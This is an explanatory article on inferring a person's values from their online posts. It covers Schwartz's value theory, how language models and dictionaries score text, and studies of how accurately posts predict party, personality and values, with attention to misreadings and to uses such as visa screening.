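# Inferring a person's values from their public online writing, and how it fails

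## What it means to infer a person's values from their writing

Inferring someone's values from their public writing means reading what they have posted online and concluding what matters to them beyond the subject of any one post. People do this informally all the time. Researchers, social media platforms, AI assistants and governments do it too, often with software that can process thousands of posts.

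Suppose a developer wants to build housing on open land in Mara's town, and Mara often posts against the plan. She then asks an AI assistant to give $500 of her money to local causes. The assistant might conclude from her posts that she loves green space and send the money to a land trust. But she could have written the same posts mainly because she distrusts the town council, in which case she might rather fund a local newspaper. She could also have been supporting neighbours whose gardens back onto the site, or venting at an easy target after a bad week. Several of these may be true at once. She might also welcome new housing anywhere else in town, and want half the money to go to a homeless shelter.

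### Attitudes, preferences and values

The posts most directly show an attitude. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. Mara's attitude is towards one specific thing, the development, which she opposes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y", where A is a particular person or group. Mara's request depends on preferences, such as whether she ranks the land trust above the food bank, and a post against a building site is weak evidence about that. She may not have ranked them yet. If a little thought would lead her to only one ranking, an assistant's guess can be right or wrong. But there is no existing answer for the guess to match if thought could lead her to several rankings,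 or if the two options have too little in common for anything to settle it.

Values are broader than either. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of values most of this research uses, defines values in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. The differences in importance matter most. Hanel and colleagues report that people in most countries rank care for those close to them highest and power lowest, so the assistant learns very little about Mara from knowing that she values kindness. It would help to know which of her values she puts first when two of them conflict.

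Inferring a value from an attitude is hard because the two don't correspond one to one. An attitude or act usually bears on more than one value, as Schwartz (2022) points out, and the trade-off among those values guides what the person does, usually without much awareness. People on opposite sides of a question also tend to appeal to different values. In an example from Hanel and colleagues, supporters of access to abortion cite freedom and opponents cite the sanctity of life. This doesn't show that either side scorns the other's value, just as Mara's posts don't show that she is indifferent to people who need homes. Some attitudes hardly express values at all. In a 1994 experiment by Maio and Olson, values predicted attitudes towards a social event only among participants whose attitudes served to express their values.

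### The Schwartz values

Schwartz's original list has ten values in four groups, with hedonism on the border between two of them.

| Group | Value | What the person is after |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
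| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society |
| | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms |
| | Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| | Universalism | Tolerance, and protection for all people and for nature |

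Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Samples from 67 nations support this arrangement. It also predicts that an attitude that correlates most positively with one value should correlate less positively with values farther from it on the circle. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Those who put more weight on conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and those who put more weight on universalism and hedonism tended to agree more.

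Mara's posts fit several places on this circle. Love of green space belongs to universalism, and loyalty to neighbours belongs to benevolence, which is next to it. A wish to keep the town as it was belongs to tradition or security. Distrust of the council might come from self-direction, which is across the circle from tradition and security.

Ten values can also be too coarse. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. Universalism became three values: tolerance, concern for people in general, and protection of nature. Security became two, personal and societal. In a study they cite from Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own safety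 did not predict it at all. The split in universalism matters most for the assistant, because someone who scores high on the broad value might give everything to the land trust or everything to the food bank.

All of this describes a person's current views. Reflective endorsement is what she would still stand by after getting the relevant information, having time to think and seeing where her views conflict. Mara might learn that the plan keeps half the land as a public park. She might also notice that her opposition to the development may conflict with her complaints about her daughter's rent. After both discoveries, she might still oppose the development or change her mind completely, and her existing posts don't show which.

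### The chain of inference, and where errors enter

Five things lie between Mara's considered values and the fate of her $500:

1. what she would endorse on reflection
2. what she now believes and wants
3. what she chooses to post
4. what a reader or a model takes from the posts
5. what somebody does with that conclusion

What she believes now may differ from what she would endorse if she were better informed and more consistent. If she has misread the planning documents, even a perfectly accurate account of her current beliefs will include the mistake.

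People post only a selection of what they believe, which makes their values harder to infer. Mara writes about what angers her and what her followers will applaud, and she leaves out anything that might lose her friends. Schwartz notes that people with strongly ethnocentric peers find it hard to express universalism values. According to Schwartz, people also tend to become aware of their values only when a decision sets two of them against each other. A person may therefore seldom write about a value that nothing in her life threatens, and Mara's posts could overstate how much she cares about whatever is currently in dispute.

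Readers disagree about which values a post expresses. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans to recognise the 19 Schwartz values and had each person rate how strongly 30 posts from X expressed each value. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across all posts, average agreement between two people rating the same post was 0.201, on a scale where 1 means they ordered the values identically and 0 means their orderings were unrelated. Without further training, the language model GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.165, but training it on posts where raters agreed raised its agreement above the human figure.

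These numbers overstate the disagreement, as Epstein and colleagues stress. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero and one changed answer can reorder the whole list. Two raters who each see one value in a post, but not the same one, score about −0.05 despite agreeing on the other 17. More worryingly, for eight of the 19 values, how important the value was to a rater predicted how readily that rater saw it in posts. Someone who prizes security may see it in Mara's writing because they value it themselves. The raters were also judging what a post expressed, which is easier than judging what its author values.

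In *Accurate Personality Judgment*, David Funder describes how people judge each other's personalities, and his model helps to sort these errors. In the model, a judgment is accurate when relevant behaviour is available to the judge, and the judge detects it and uses it correctly. The model concerns traits such as sociability, but these conditions apply fairly well to values too. Better software can improve detection and use, but it can't supply evidence that Mara never posted.

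The last step is from conclusion to action, where even a correct reading can go wrong if somebody applies it to a question it does not answer. How much that matters depends on who is using it:

- Researchers compare groups. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) measures the values that online communities express, and stops short of claims about the wider cultural backgrounds of their members.
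- Feeds rank posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a language model that scores posts for the 19 values so that users can reorder what they see.
- Employers want to predict how staff will behave, and Kimura (2023), in *Assessment of Personal Values for Data-Driven Human Resource Management*, reviews methods that estimate values from e-mails and tweets.
- Assistants act for the user. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document in which the company Anthropic sets out how its assistant Claude should behave, warn against too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants and tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.
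- Governments screen people. The US State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) extended its review of applicants' online presence to foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals from October 1, and instructed them to make all their social media profiles public.

Of these cases, the visa case has the highest stakes for the person who wrote the posts. USCIS (2025), the agency that decides on immigration benefits, added a check for "anti-American activity" to its social media vetting and said such activity would weigh overwhelmingly against an applicant in discretionary decisions. Northeastern University cites media reports of a cable telling consular officers to look for hostility towards American culture, institutions or founding principles. An officer who infers hostility towards a country from an angry post about one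 policy has gone from an attitude to something much more like a value. According to the IANS news agency report *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026), the State Department did not say how officers would evaluate posts or which ones could affect a decision. Opening private profiles also lets officials see remarks meant for friends.

### Saying, doing and endorsing

A claim that some system "knows what Mara values" can mean that the system predicts what she will say, predicts what she will do, or has found what she would endorse. People often confuse these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

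Predicting what she will say is probably the easiest. A program given a hundred of her posts about the development can predict that the next will have the same subject and tone, without representing her values.

Predicting what Mara will do is a separate problem from inferring her values. Hanel and colleagues report that attitudes predict voting better than they predict staying off drugs, and that they predict behaviour better when the attitude and the behaviour match in action, target, context and time. On that evidence, Mara's posts should be a decent guide to whether she signs a petition against the development, but a poor guide to how she would split a donation. The link between values and behaviour is even less well tested. One study found that openness values predicted attitudes to hunting, which in turn predicted how often people hunted, but it relied on people's own reports of their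 hunting. As of 2021, Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had followed the whole path from values through attitudes to behaviour that researchers had observed.

Behaviour doesn't settle what a person endorses either. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, which would make Mara's preferences whatever she picks. Economists largely did not adopt this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and there are good reasons to distinguish preferences from choices. Circumstances limit what people can act on. Schwartz gives the example of parents who avoid risky activities because they have children to support, however much they like adventure. People also do things they don't endorse. If Mara stays up until two in the morning reading angry threads, a system could predict this perfectly without establishing whether she wants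 more of them.

### Self-report as the yardstick

Researchers mostly check an inferred profile against self-report, the person's own answers to a questionnaire. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important abstract goals are to them. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people and say how similar they are to each one.

The comparison is usually a correlation, written *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. To calculate it, researchers convert each person's two scores to distances from the average, measured in standard deviations, then multiply each pair of distances and average the products. A positive *r* means that people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation does not measure whether scores are too high or too low overall, so if a program overstated everyone's concern for security by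 the same amount, *r* would not change.

Kimura reports a median correlation of 0.47 between people's ratings of their own values and others' ratings of those values. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, then for two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating also gets the higher rating from others about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That gap does not show who is right. Values are by definition things people think desirable, so it is easy to give flattering answers to questionnaires about them. Some respondents do this on purpose to make an impression and others deceive themselves, and scores on both questionnaires correlate with measures of this tendency. Some scholars think the problem is minor in anonymous surveys, but it is harder to dismiss when the respondent is applying for a job. People also tend to rate every value as important, which makes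 it harder for researchers to determine how they rank their values.

The alternatives have not replaced self-report. Kimura found no evidence that ratings by others predict behaviour better than self-reports, and friends' ratings can also be flattering. Implicit tests, which try to measure values indirectly, seem less open to impression management, but when people take them twice, their results correlate at only about 0.44. That is low for something that is supposed to last for years. So when a profile inferred from someone's writing disagrees with their questionnaire, the profile may reflect something the person would not admit, or it may be wrong. The correlation between the profile and the questionnaire is not enough to determine which.

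Even an honest answer can be misunderstood. When researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the UK to describe situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of ending racism. Across the 23 values in the study, it was rare for more than half the people in a country to give the same example. Two people with identical scores for equality could therefore want Mara's $500 to go to different places.

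## How posts are turned into a value profile

A value profile is a set of scores that estimate how much each value matters to one person. To build one from Mara's posts, software has to turn her remarks about meadows and council meetings into numbers that researchers can compare with her questionnaire scores. Most methods label small pieces of text and then combine the labels.

### From posts to scores

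Researchers first decide which text to collect, and that choice shapes the result. Epstein and colleagues, whose raters looked for values in posts from X, had GPT-4o remove posts that were hard to understand, such as those that needed outside context. This removed more than a third of the 142,652 posts they could display. The filter made sense for a study of posts in general, but in a profile of Mara it would probably remove her in-jokes and half her replies to neighbours.

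The next step is to split the text into units. A post is an obvious unit, but a chat has no clear breaks. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), which profiles people from their private chats, starts a new unit after two hours of silence. The exact gap mattered little on three test chats, where gaps from half an hour to 12 hours gave profiles that correlated with the two-hour version at about 0.99 or higher.

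A language model then labels each unit for each value on a scale from 1, meaning that the writer rejects the value, to 5, meaning that the writer strongly demonstrates it. A separate label, −1, means that the unit contains no evidence either way. When Koo and colleagues left out this label in pilot tests, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up. That would have badly distorted the profiles, because some values seldom come up. The model found evidence about tradition in only 18% of conversations and about universalism in 21%, compared with more than 94% for self-direction.

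The model also gives two scores from 0 to 100. Confidence is how clearly the unit shows a particular value, and insightfulness is how useful the unit is for judging the writer's values overall. Together they set the weight *w* of each rating *s*:

*w* = (0.2 + 0.8 × insightfulness/100) × confidence/100

The score for a value is the weighted average of its ratings, leaving out units with no evidence:

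score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

With these settings, a unit with full marks for insightfulness counts five times as much as one with none. Koo and colleagues chose these settings because pilot participants found that the resulting profiles fitted their relationships better.

Suppose Mara has written three posts, and a model rates them for protection of nature:

| Post | Rating | Confidence | Insightfulness | Weight |
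|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My daughter heard her first skylark in that meadow. Once it's gone, it's gone." | 5 | 80 | 75 | 0.64 |
| "The council voted on this at 11 p.m. with six people in the room." | No evidence | – | 50 | – |
| "Who needs skylarks when we could have forty more parking spaces?" | 1 | 40 | 50 | 0.24 |

Her score is (0.64 × 5 + 0.24 × 1) / (0.64 + 0.24), or about 3.9. The third post is sarcastic, but the model took it literally and gave it a 1. If it had recognized the sarcasm and given the post a 5, her score would be 5. Without the "no evidence" option, the model might have given the council post a 1 as well. At the same weight as the third post, that rating would lower her score to 3.3, although she has written nothing against nature.

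None of the three posts bears on concern for people in general, so that value gets no score. This is the right result, because she may want half her money to go to a homeless shelter and never have posted about it. But some later calculations need a number for every value. For example, Koo and colleagues fill in missing scores with averages when they group a person's similar relationships.

They also calculate a margin of error for each score. Mara's 3.9 would have a margin of roughly 2.7 in either direction, which makes the score almost uninformative on a five-point scale. If both posts had received a 5, the margin would be zero, even with only two posts. The margin depends on how much the ratings differ from one another and how many there are, so it doesn't account for a mistake that the model makes every time.

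Averaging is only one way to combine ratings. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) label Reddit comments 0 for opposing a value, 1 for weak support, 2 for strong support and X for no evidence. A person keeps their highest score until they explicitly reject the value, which resets the score to 0. Mara posted her misread joke last, so this rule would score her 0, as an opponent of protecting nature. If she had posted the joke first and the skylark memory afterwards, she would score 2. The rule is for single conversations, and applying it to years of posts would let one misreading cancel all the support that came before it.

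### Counting words

Early programs just counted words. For the Schwartz values, the main tool was the Personal Values Dictionary of 2020. According to *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023), it has 1,068 terms, which its makers drew from text by more than 180,000 people.

Counting dictionary words ignores who or what each word is about. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a short text about school. The words "friendly" and "goal" describe the pupil at the next desk, and "money" is something the writer picked up, but all three are counted towards the writer's own values. The count also misses the writer's pleasure at a teacher's praise, which suggests that achievement matters to them, because the text contains none of the dictionary's words for achievement.

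A dictionary built on Schwartz's list can find only the values on that list. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) instead took their categories from what people wrote. They recruited 767 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guided their life and for at least six more about what they had done in the past week, and also completed the Schwartz Value Survey. Software then looked for words that tended to occur together and found 16 themes in the essays on values, such as religion, work and honesty, and 27 in the essays on behaviour, such as chores and pet care. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

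The value themes matched the questionnaire only weakly. People who used more religious words tended to score higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, but most correlations were far smaller than expected from two measures of the same thing. The value themes also predicted what people said they had done better than the questionnaire did. They had at least a small correlation with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, compared with 6 for the questionnaire scores.

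Boyd and colleagues then counted the same value words in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users who had each written at least 200 words. For the 1,260 who had also taken the questionnaire, the questionnaire scores matched the words even less well than before. This time the behaviour themes came from the status updates too, and the value words again had many more links with those themes than the questionnaire scores did.

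Boyd and colleagues concluded that questionnaires are inadequate as "ground truth", the correct answer against which to check a method. One reason is that questionnaires make people rate themselves on values that researchers have picked in advance. In answer to an open question, someone might say that working hard or being a good mother matters to them, which scores on ten values would not record. Another reason is that most studies linking values to behaviour compare one self-report with another, so they may only show that people describe themselves consistently. Boyd and colleagues also describe a participant who wrote about honest work and staying positive, and who used words from the work theme at more than four times the average rate. That person's questionnaire scores were unremarkable except for a very low one for power.

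These are good reasons to doubt the questionnaire, but weaker reasons to trust the word counts. The threshold for a link was very low, since a theme only had to explain about 1% of the variation between people. More importantly, the value themes and the behaviour themes both came from the same person's writing. Someone who likes writing about church will do so in an essay on values and in an essay on the past week, whatever they value most. In the Facebook study, Boyd and colleagues removed the words that appeared in both sets of themes, which helps, but a person's favourite subjects still appear throughout their posts. The study had no independent record of what anyone did.

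### Trained classifiers and language models

Later programs learned from examples. *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features* (2020) describes models that learned to predict the questionnaire scores of Facebook users in Singapore from the kinds of words they used. Other researchers trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on passages that people had labelled for values. According to Epstein and colleagues, van der Meer and colleagues used one in 2023 to build value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. In 2024, Borenstein and colleagues trained models to detect whether a value was present in a post and whether the post was for or against it, and found strong hostility to conformity in a forum for vegans.

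Ye and colleagues developed their own method, generative psychometrics for values, as language models began to take over this work. GPT-3.5 first rewrites a text as short statements of the writer's outlook, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A second model, trained for the purpose, judges whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The person's score is the average over the relevant statements. Because the first model works out whose outlook a sentence describes, the method avoids attributing someone else's outlook to the writer, as in the example of the pupil at the next desk.

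Ye and colleagues applied both this method and the Personal Values Dictionary to 791 blogs. For each of the four broad groups of Schwartz values, the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. They treat this as modest support for their method because the correlations are at least positive. But correlations this small mean the two methods would rank the bloggers in almost unrelated orders. At most one can be a good measure of these people's values, and the comparison doesn't show which.

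Recent work mostly skips the special training and gives a general language model the definitions of the values along with the text. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* puts all 19 definitions into one prompt (the written instructions for the model) and includes the post's images and links. Trained classifiers are still used. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) looks for the 19 values in political texts, treating each value as a separate yes-or-no question, and includes prompted language models among its methods.

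With prompts, small differences in wording can change what a score means. To pre-select posts for their raters, Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o that a post can reflect a value by supporting it or by opposing it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which rates the answers of AI models instead of posts, counts only support, and adds that merely naming a value is not evidence of it. Suppose Mara mocks her town's Founders' Day parade. Her score for tradition would depend on whose instructions the model followed:

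| Instructions | Post mocking a tradition | Post unrelated to tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues (pre-selection) | Up to 6 | 0 |
| *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* | Low | Low |
| Koo and colleagues | 1 | No evidence |
| Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh | 0 | No evidence |
| Ye and colleagues | Negative | Unmeasured |

The first approach works for finding posts related to tradition, but if it were used to measure Mara's values, it could give her the same score as the parade's organiser.

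### Answering a questionnaire as the author

A language model can also skip the labels and fill in a questionnaire with the answers it predicts the author would give. An early version was PsyCoT, a 2023 method for assessing personality. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PsyCoT as having the model work through a questionnaire item by item and update its assessment of the person as it goes.

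In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) inferred people's values from their conversations with a chatbot. Twenty people chatted with it about their daily lives over several weeks, sending an average of about 159 messages each. A model then answered all 57 items of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire on each person's behalf and gave its reasons. The researchers averaged the three items that measure each value and subtracted the person's average across all 57 items, so that each score shows how a value ranks against the person's other values. The results matched people's own answers moderately well, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

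The model's answers are easy to compare with a participant's self-report because both answer the same questions. But the model answers every item, including those the chats don't cover. One participant noticed that the system tended to put technology and maths first on subjects he had never raised.

A model may also fail to detect that its evidence is too thin. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026), ten models used about 2.4 million private Instagram messages to predict how 80 adolescents had answered questionnaires on matters such as social support and sleep. The models often inferred from supportive messages that a teenager felt supported, even when the teenager's own answers indicated otherwise. The same problem seems likely to arise with values, though these questionnaires didn't measure them. A thread of neighbours thanking Mara shows that she helped them, but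 not whether she did it out of kindness, a sense of duty or dislike of the developer.

### Whose reading a label records

Researchers usually check a model's labels against people's labels, which assumes that people broadly agree. Epstein and colleagues tested this with posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans. Their 1,079 raters produced 32,370 sets of ratings on 5,211 posts, with a median of six people per post. Agreement was 0.201 between two individual raters and 0.260 between one rater and the average of everyone else who rated the post, so the raters partly agreed about the posts. After training on the 600 posts where raters agreed most, GPT-4o reached 0.294, about the same as the average of eight or more people.

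Some raters also explained their answers. In a post warning of a large solar storm, one rater saw care for others in the decision to share the warning, while another thought of the northern lights and saw humility and a love of nature. In a post about a football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher, one rater focused on the thanks and another on the player's success. It is hard to call any of these readings a mistake, because the raters were looking at different parts of the same post.

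Epstein and colleagues therefore tried to predict which values each reader would see in a post. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers picked the 25 questions that best captured how the raters differed. One question was how strongly a post about getting out the nice plates for the holidays expresses hedonism. Each of the 1,079 raters answered the 25 questions, and another model combined their answers with the trained GPT-4o's labels. Agreement between the predictions and the raters rose to 0.334, two-thirds higher than agreement between two people. The predictions changed most for humility, caring and dependability, the values people disagreed about most.

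That is still low, though this measure of agreement is harsh. It matters more for Mara that the model improved by learning about the reader. The value someone sees in a post depends partly on who they are, so a label reflects both the reader and the post. Calibrating the model to the reader is useful for arranging a person's own feed, since that person will be reading it. But if an employer answered the 25 questions and used the system to profile Mara, the system would reproduce the employer's way of reading her, perhaps more consistently than the employer could. Calibrating it to Mara would come closer to what she thinks her posts express, but the study didn't test this because participants didn't rate their own posts.

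### Values expressed and values held

Even if every reader agreed on which value a post expresses, its author might not hold it. Irony is the simplest case. One participant in Koo and colleagues' study got a low rating for universalism in his chats with his mother because the model had taken a joke literally. Another had exchanged threatening religious language with a friend as an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. Koo and colleagues used a fairly small model so that the chats could stay on machines they controlled, and their tests suggest that larger models would handle such nuances better. But a larger model would still lack any context the friends hadn't mentioned, such as which film they had watched together.

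Quoting a post puts someone else's values into a person's feed. Mara might repost the developer's promise of "safe streets for growing families" and add only "Sure." The promise expresses security, but almost all the words are the developer's. When a post on X quoted another, Epstein and colleagues showed raters both texts together. That suits a study of what readers see, but a profile of Mara needs to separate her words from the developer's.

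Criticism is harder, because a model can interpret the wording correctly and still infer the wrong value. If Mara writes that the council broke its own planning rules, her post appeals to respect for rules, but she may care about rules or may have chosen the argument most likely to stop the development. Koo and colleagues found a similar problem when their model attributed one man's effort to finish a group project to concern for the group's welfare, and he replied that he "just wanted to get things done".

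For this reason, they present their profiles as "demonstrated values", the values a person expresses in a particular relationship, rather than as estimates of what people value in general. One participant told them that he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested, which could be true even if every label on those chats was correct.

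## How accurate the profiles are

To check whether a profile fits its author, researchers have to compare it with something other than the posts it came from. Only a few small studies have done this for values using language models. There is much more evidence on inferring party support and personality, which gives a fair idea of how much ordinary posts reveal.

### Guessing someone's party

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, used two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether people were Republicans or Democrats. They gave the models 22,265 arguments from the debating site Debate.org, written by 3,511 users who had stated their party.

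Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues inferred it from where people commented and how others voted on those comments. They collected comments on popular posts in r/Conservative and r/democrats, dropped anyone whose comments there got more downvotes than upvotes on average, and picked 1,000 people from each forum. They then gathered up to 100 recent comments by each person, left out those in the two partisan forums, and combined the rest into one text per person for each forum.

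They report results as F1 scores. For Republicans, F1 combines precision (the share of people the model calls Republican who really are) with recall (the share of actual Republicans the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model judges 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. It labels 90 people Republican, 75 of them correctly, so its precision is 75/90, its recall is 75/100, and its F1 is 0.79. It labels the other 110 people Democrat, 85 of them correctly, which gives an F1 of 0.81. The two F1 scores average 0.80, and the model has judged 160 of the 200 people correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

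GPT-4o scored only 0.606 when it guessed a person's party from a single Reddit text outside politics. It also rated its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Its least confident guesses were about as good as chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. When Lee and colleagues kept only the texts with each person's highest confidence rating, an average of 2.4 out of 21, and took a majority vote among them, the score per person rose to 0.799. One or two texts outside politics can reveal a lot about a person's party, even though most seem to reveal very little.

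The gain was smaller on Debate.org, where each person had written roughly five non-political texts. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.619 on single texts to 0.685 when a person's texts were combined. A much simpler program that learned from word frequencies scored 0.612 on single texts, so GPT-4o had almost no advantage until it could combine several.

On Debate.org, arguments about religion (0.742) were nearly as revealing as arguments about politics (0.750), followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Sports, music, fashion and films were the least revealing. Subjects tended to be more revealing when people discussed them in language closer to that of politics, or when the same people discussed both. Single words can also have political associations. GPT-4o was more confident about texts on cars when they mentioned Tesla, and about texts on music when they mentioned Taylor Swift.

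Some of this material is only loosely "non-political". GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums by subject from their descriptions, putting r/climateskeptics under science and r/MarchAgainstNazis under society. Lee and colleagues therefore used a trained classifier to remove texts that looked political and repeated the test on half the users. GPT-4o scored 0.722. The classifier was not very good, so some political text probably remained.

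The Reddit users may also have been unusually easy to classify, since all had commented in a partisan forum and fitted in there. GPT-4o classified users with few upvotes about as well as those with many, which is mildly reassuring. But the sample included nobody who avoids such forums, and the models had to choose between two parties, with no option for independents or people who dislike both.

### Personality from posts

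Results for personality are weaker. Most studies use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These describe how a person tends to think, feel and behave, so the results are only a rough guide to values.

*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) is the early reference point. Peters and Matz asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to score the personality traits of 1,000 Facebook users from each person's 200 most recent status updates, without giving the models any examples to learn from. The scores correlated with users' own questionnaire results at an average of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.33, for openness. Friends did no better, with an average correlation of 0.30 for the 68 users whose Facebook friend had also filled in a short questionnaire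 about them.

A correlation of 0.3 is less impressive than it may sound. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the program puts a person on the correct side of the median is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A program whose scores correlate with people's actual scores at *r* = 0.3 puts 60% of people on the correct side of the median, compared with 50% for a coin. Two correlated scores can be treated as two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is *r*. The chance that the scores fall on opposite sides of the median is that angle divided by 180°. For *r* = 0.3 the angle is about 73°, so the program gets 40% of people wrong. It would need a correlation of about 0.81 to be right about 80% of people, as GPT-4o was when inferring Reddit users' political party. The comparison is a little unfair, because Lee and colleagues' users were all clearly on one side or the other, while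 many people are close to the median on any trait.

Later studies used different models and material. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) used two years of posts by Italian Facebook users. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a model asked the questions itself, in 20 short chats designed to bring out the five traits.

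| Study | Material | Models | Correlation with self-report, by trait | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts, 1,000 people | GPT-4 (best of two) | 0.26 to 0.33 | 58–61% |
| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts, 1,214 people | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged | 0.13 to 0.23 | 54–57% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews, 518 people | GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.25 at best | 58% at best |
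| Matšenas and colleagues | Guided chats, 33 people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62–70% |

The percentages in the last column come from the formula, so they are approximate.

Marengo and colleagues' figures are low partly because their questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which makes the self-reports unreliable. Correcting for this raises the range to 0.18 to 0.31. They also removed the effects of age and sex, so the figures exclude any accuracy the models gained by inferring a person's age or sex from their posts.

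In one study, GPT-4o and Gemini agreed with each other far more than with the people they were judging, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.83. Asking a second model to confirm a profile is therefore a poor check, because both can misread the same posts in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that longer and more personal material isn't enough by itself. The chats did better, probably because a model that asks questions can steer people towards relevant information. But with only 33 people, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true figure from about 0.14 to 0.69. Everyone also chatted with the model before filling in the questionnaire, so the chats may have influenced their answers.

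Participants rated their chat profiles and questionnaire results as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even for agreeableness and extraversion, where the two methods gave significantly different scores. So if Mara thinks her profile sounds like her, that is only weak evidence that it is right.

### Scores without reading the posts

A program can also look accurate without learning anything from the posts. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested this with 125 Facebook users who had each written at least 25 posts. GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral read each person's posts and answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person.

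The researchers compared the results with several baselines, simple methods that a useful program should beat. One drew a score at random from the general population's distribution. Another had the same models answer the questionnaire without seeing any posts.

For openness, GPT-4's scores were off by an average of 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.68 for the random draw. That advantage is no evidence that GPT-4 could tell one user from another. Gemma and Llama were off by only 0.47 when they answered without seeing any posts. The random draw is also easy to beat, because it gives extreme scores to people who don't have them. The openness scores in this sample have a standard deviation of 0.62. If they roughly follow a bell curve, giving everyone the sample's average score would also produce an average error of about 0.5, although a program wouldn't know that average in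 advance.

GPT-4's estimates were also much less accurate for people low in openness, off by about 1.1 points for the quarter with the lowest scores and about 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, so a model that tends to predict high openness will do well on average but badly for people who score low.

Posts helped in some cases. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 without posts to 0.68 with them. GPT-4 also used posts to some extent when judging agreeableness, including for people low in it. The gains varied by model and trait, and some of the largest were in models that answered very poorly without posts.

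Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models people's actual Big Five scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match those scores. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. Some of the errors in the main test may therefore come from judging someone's personality correctly but answering the questionnaire badly, rather than from misreading the posts.

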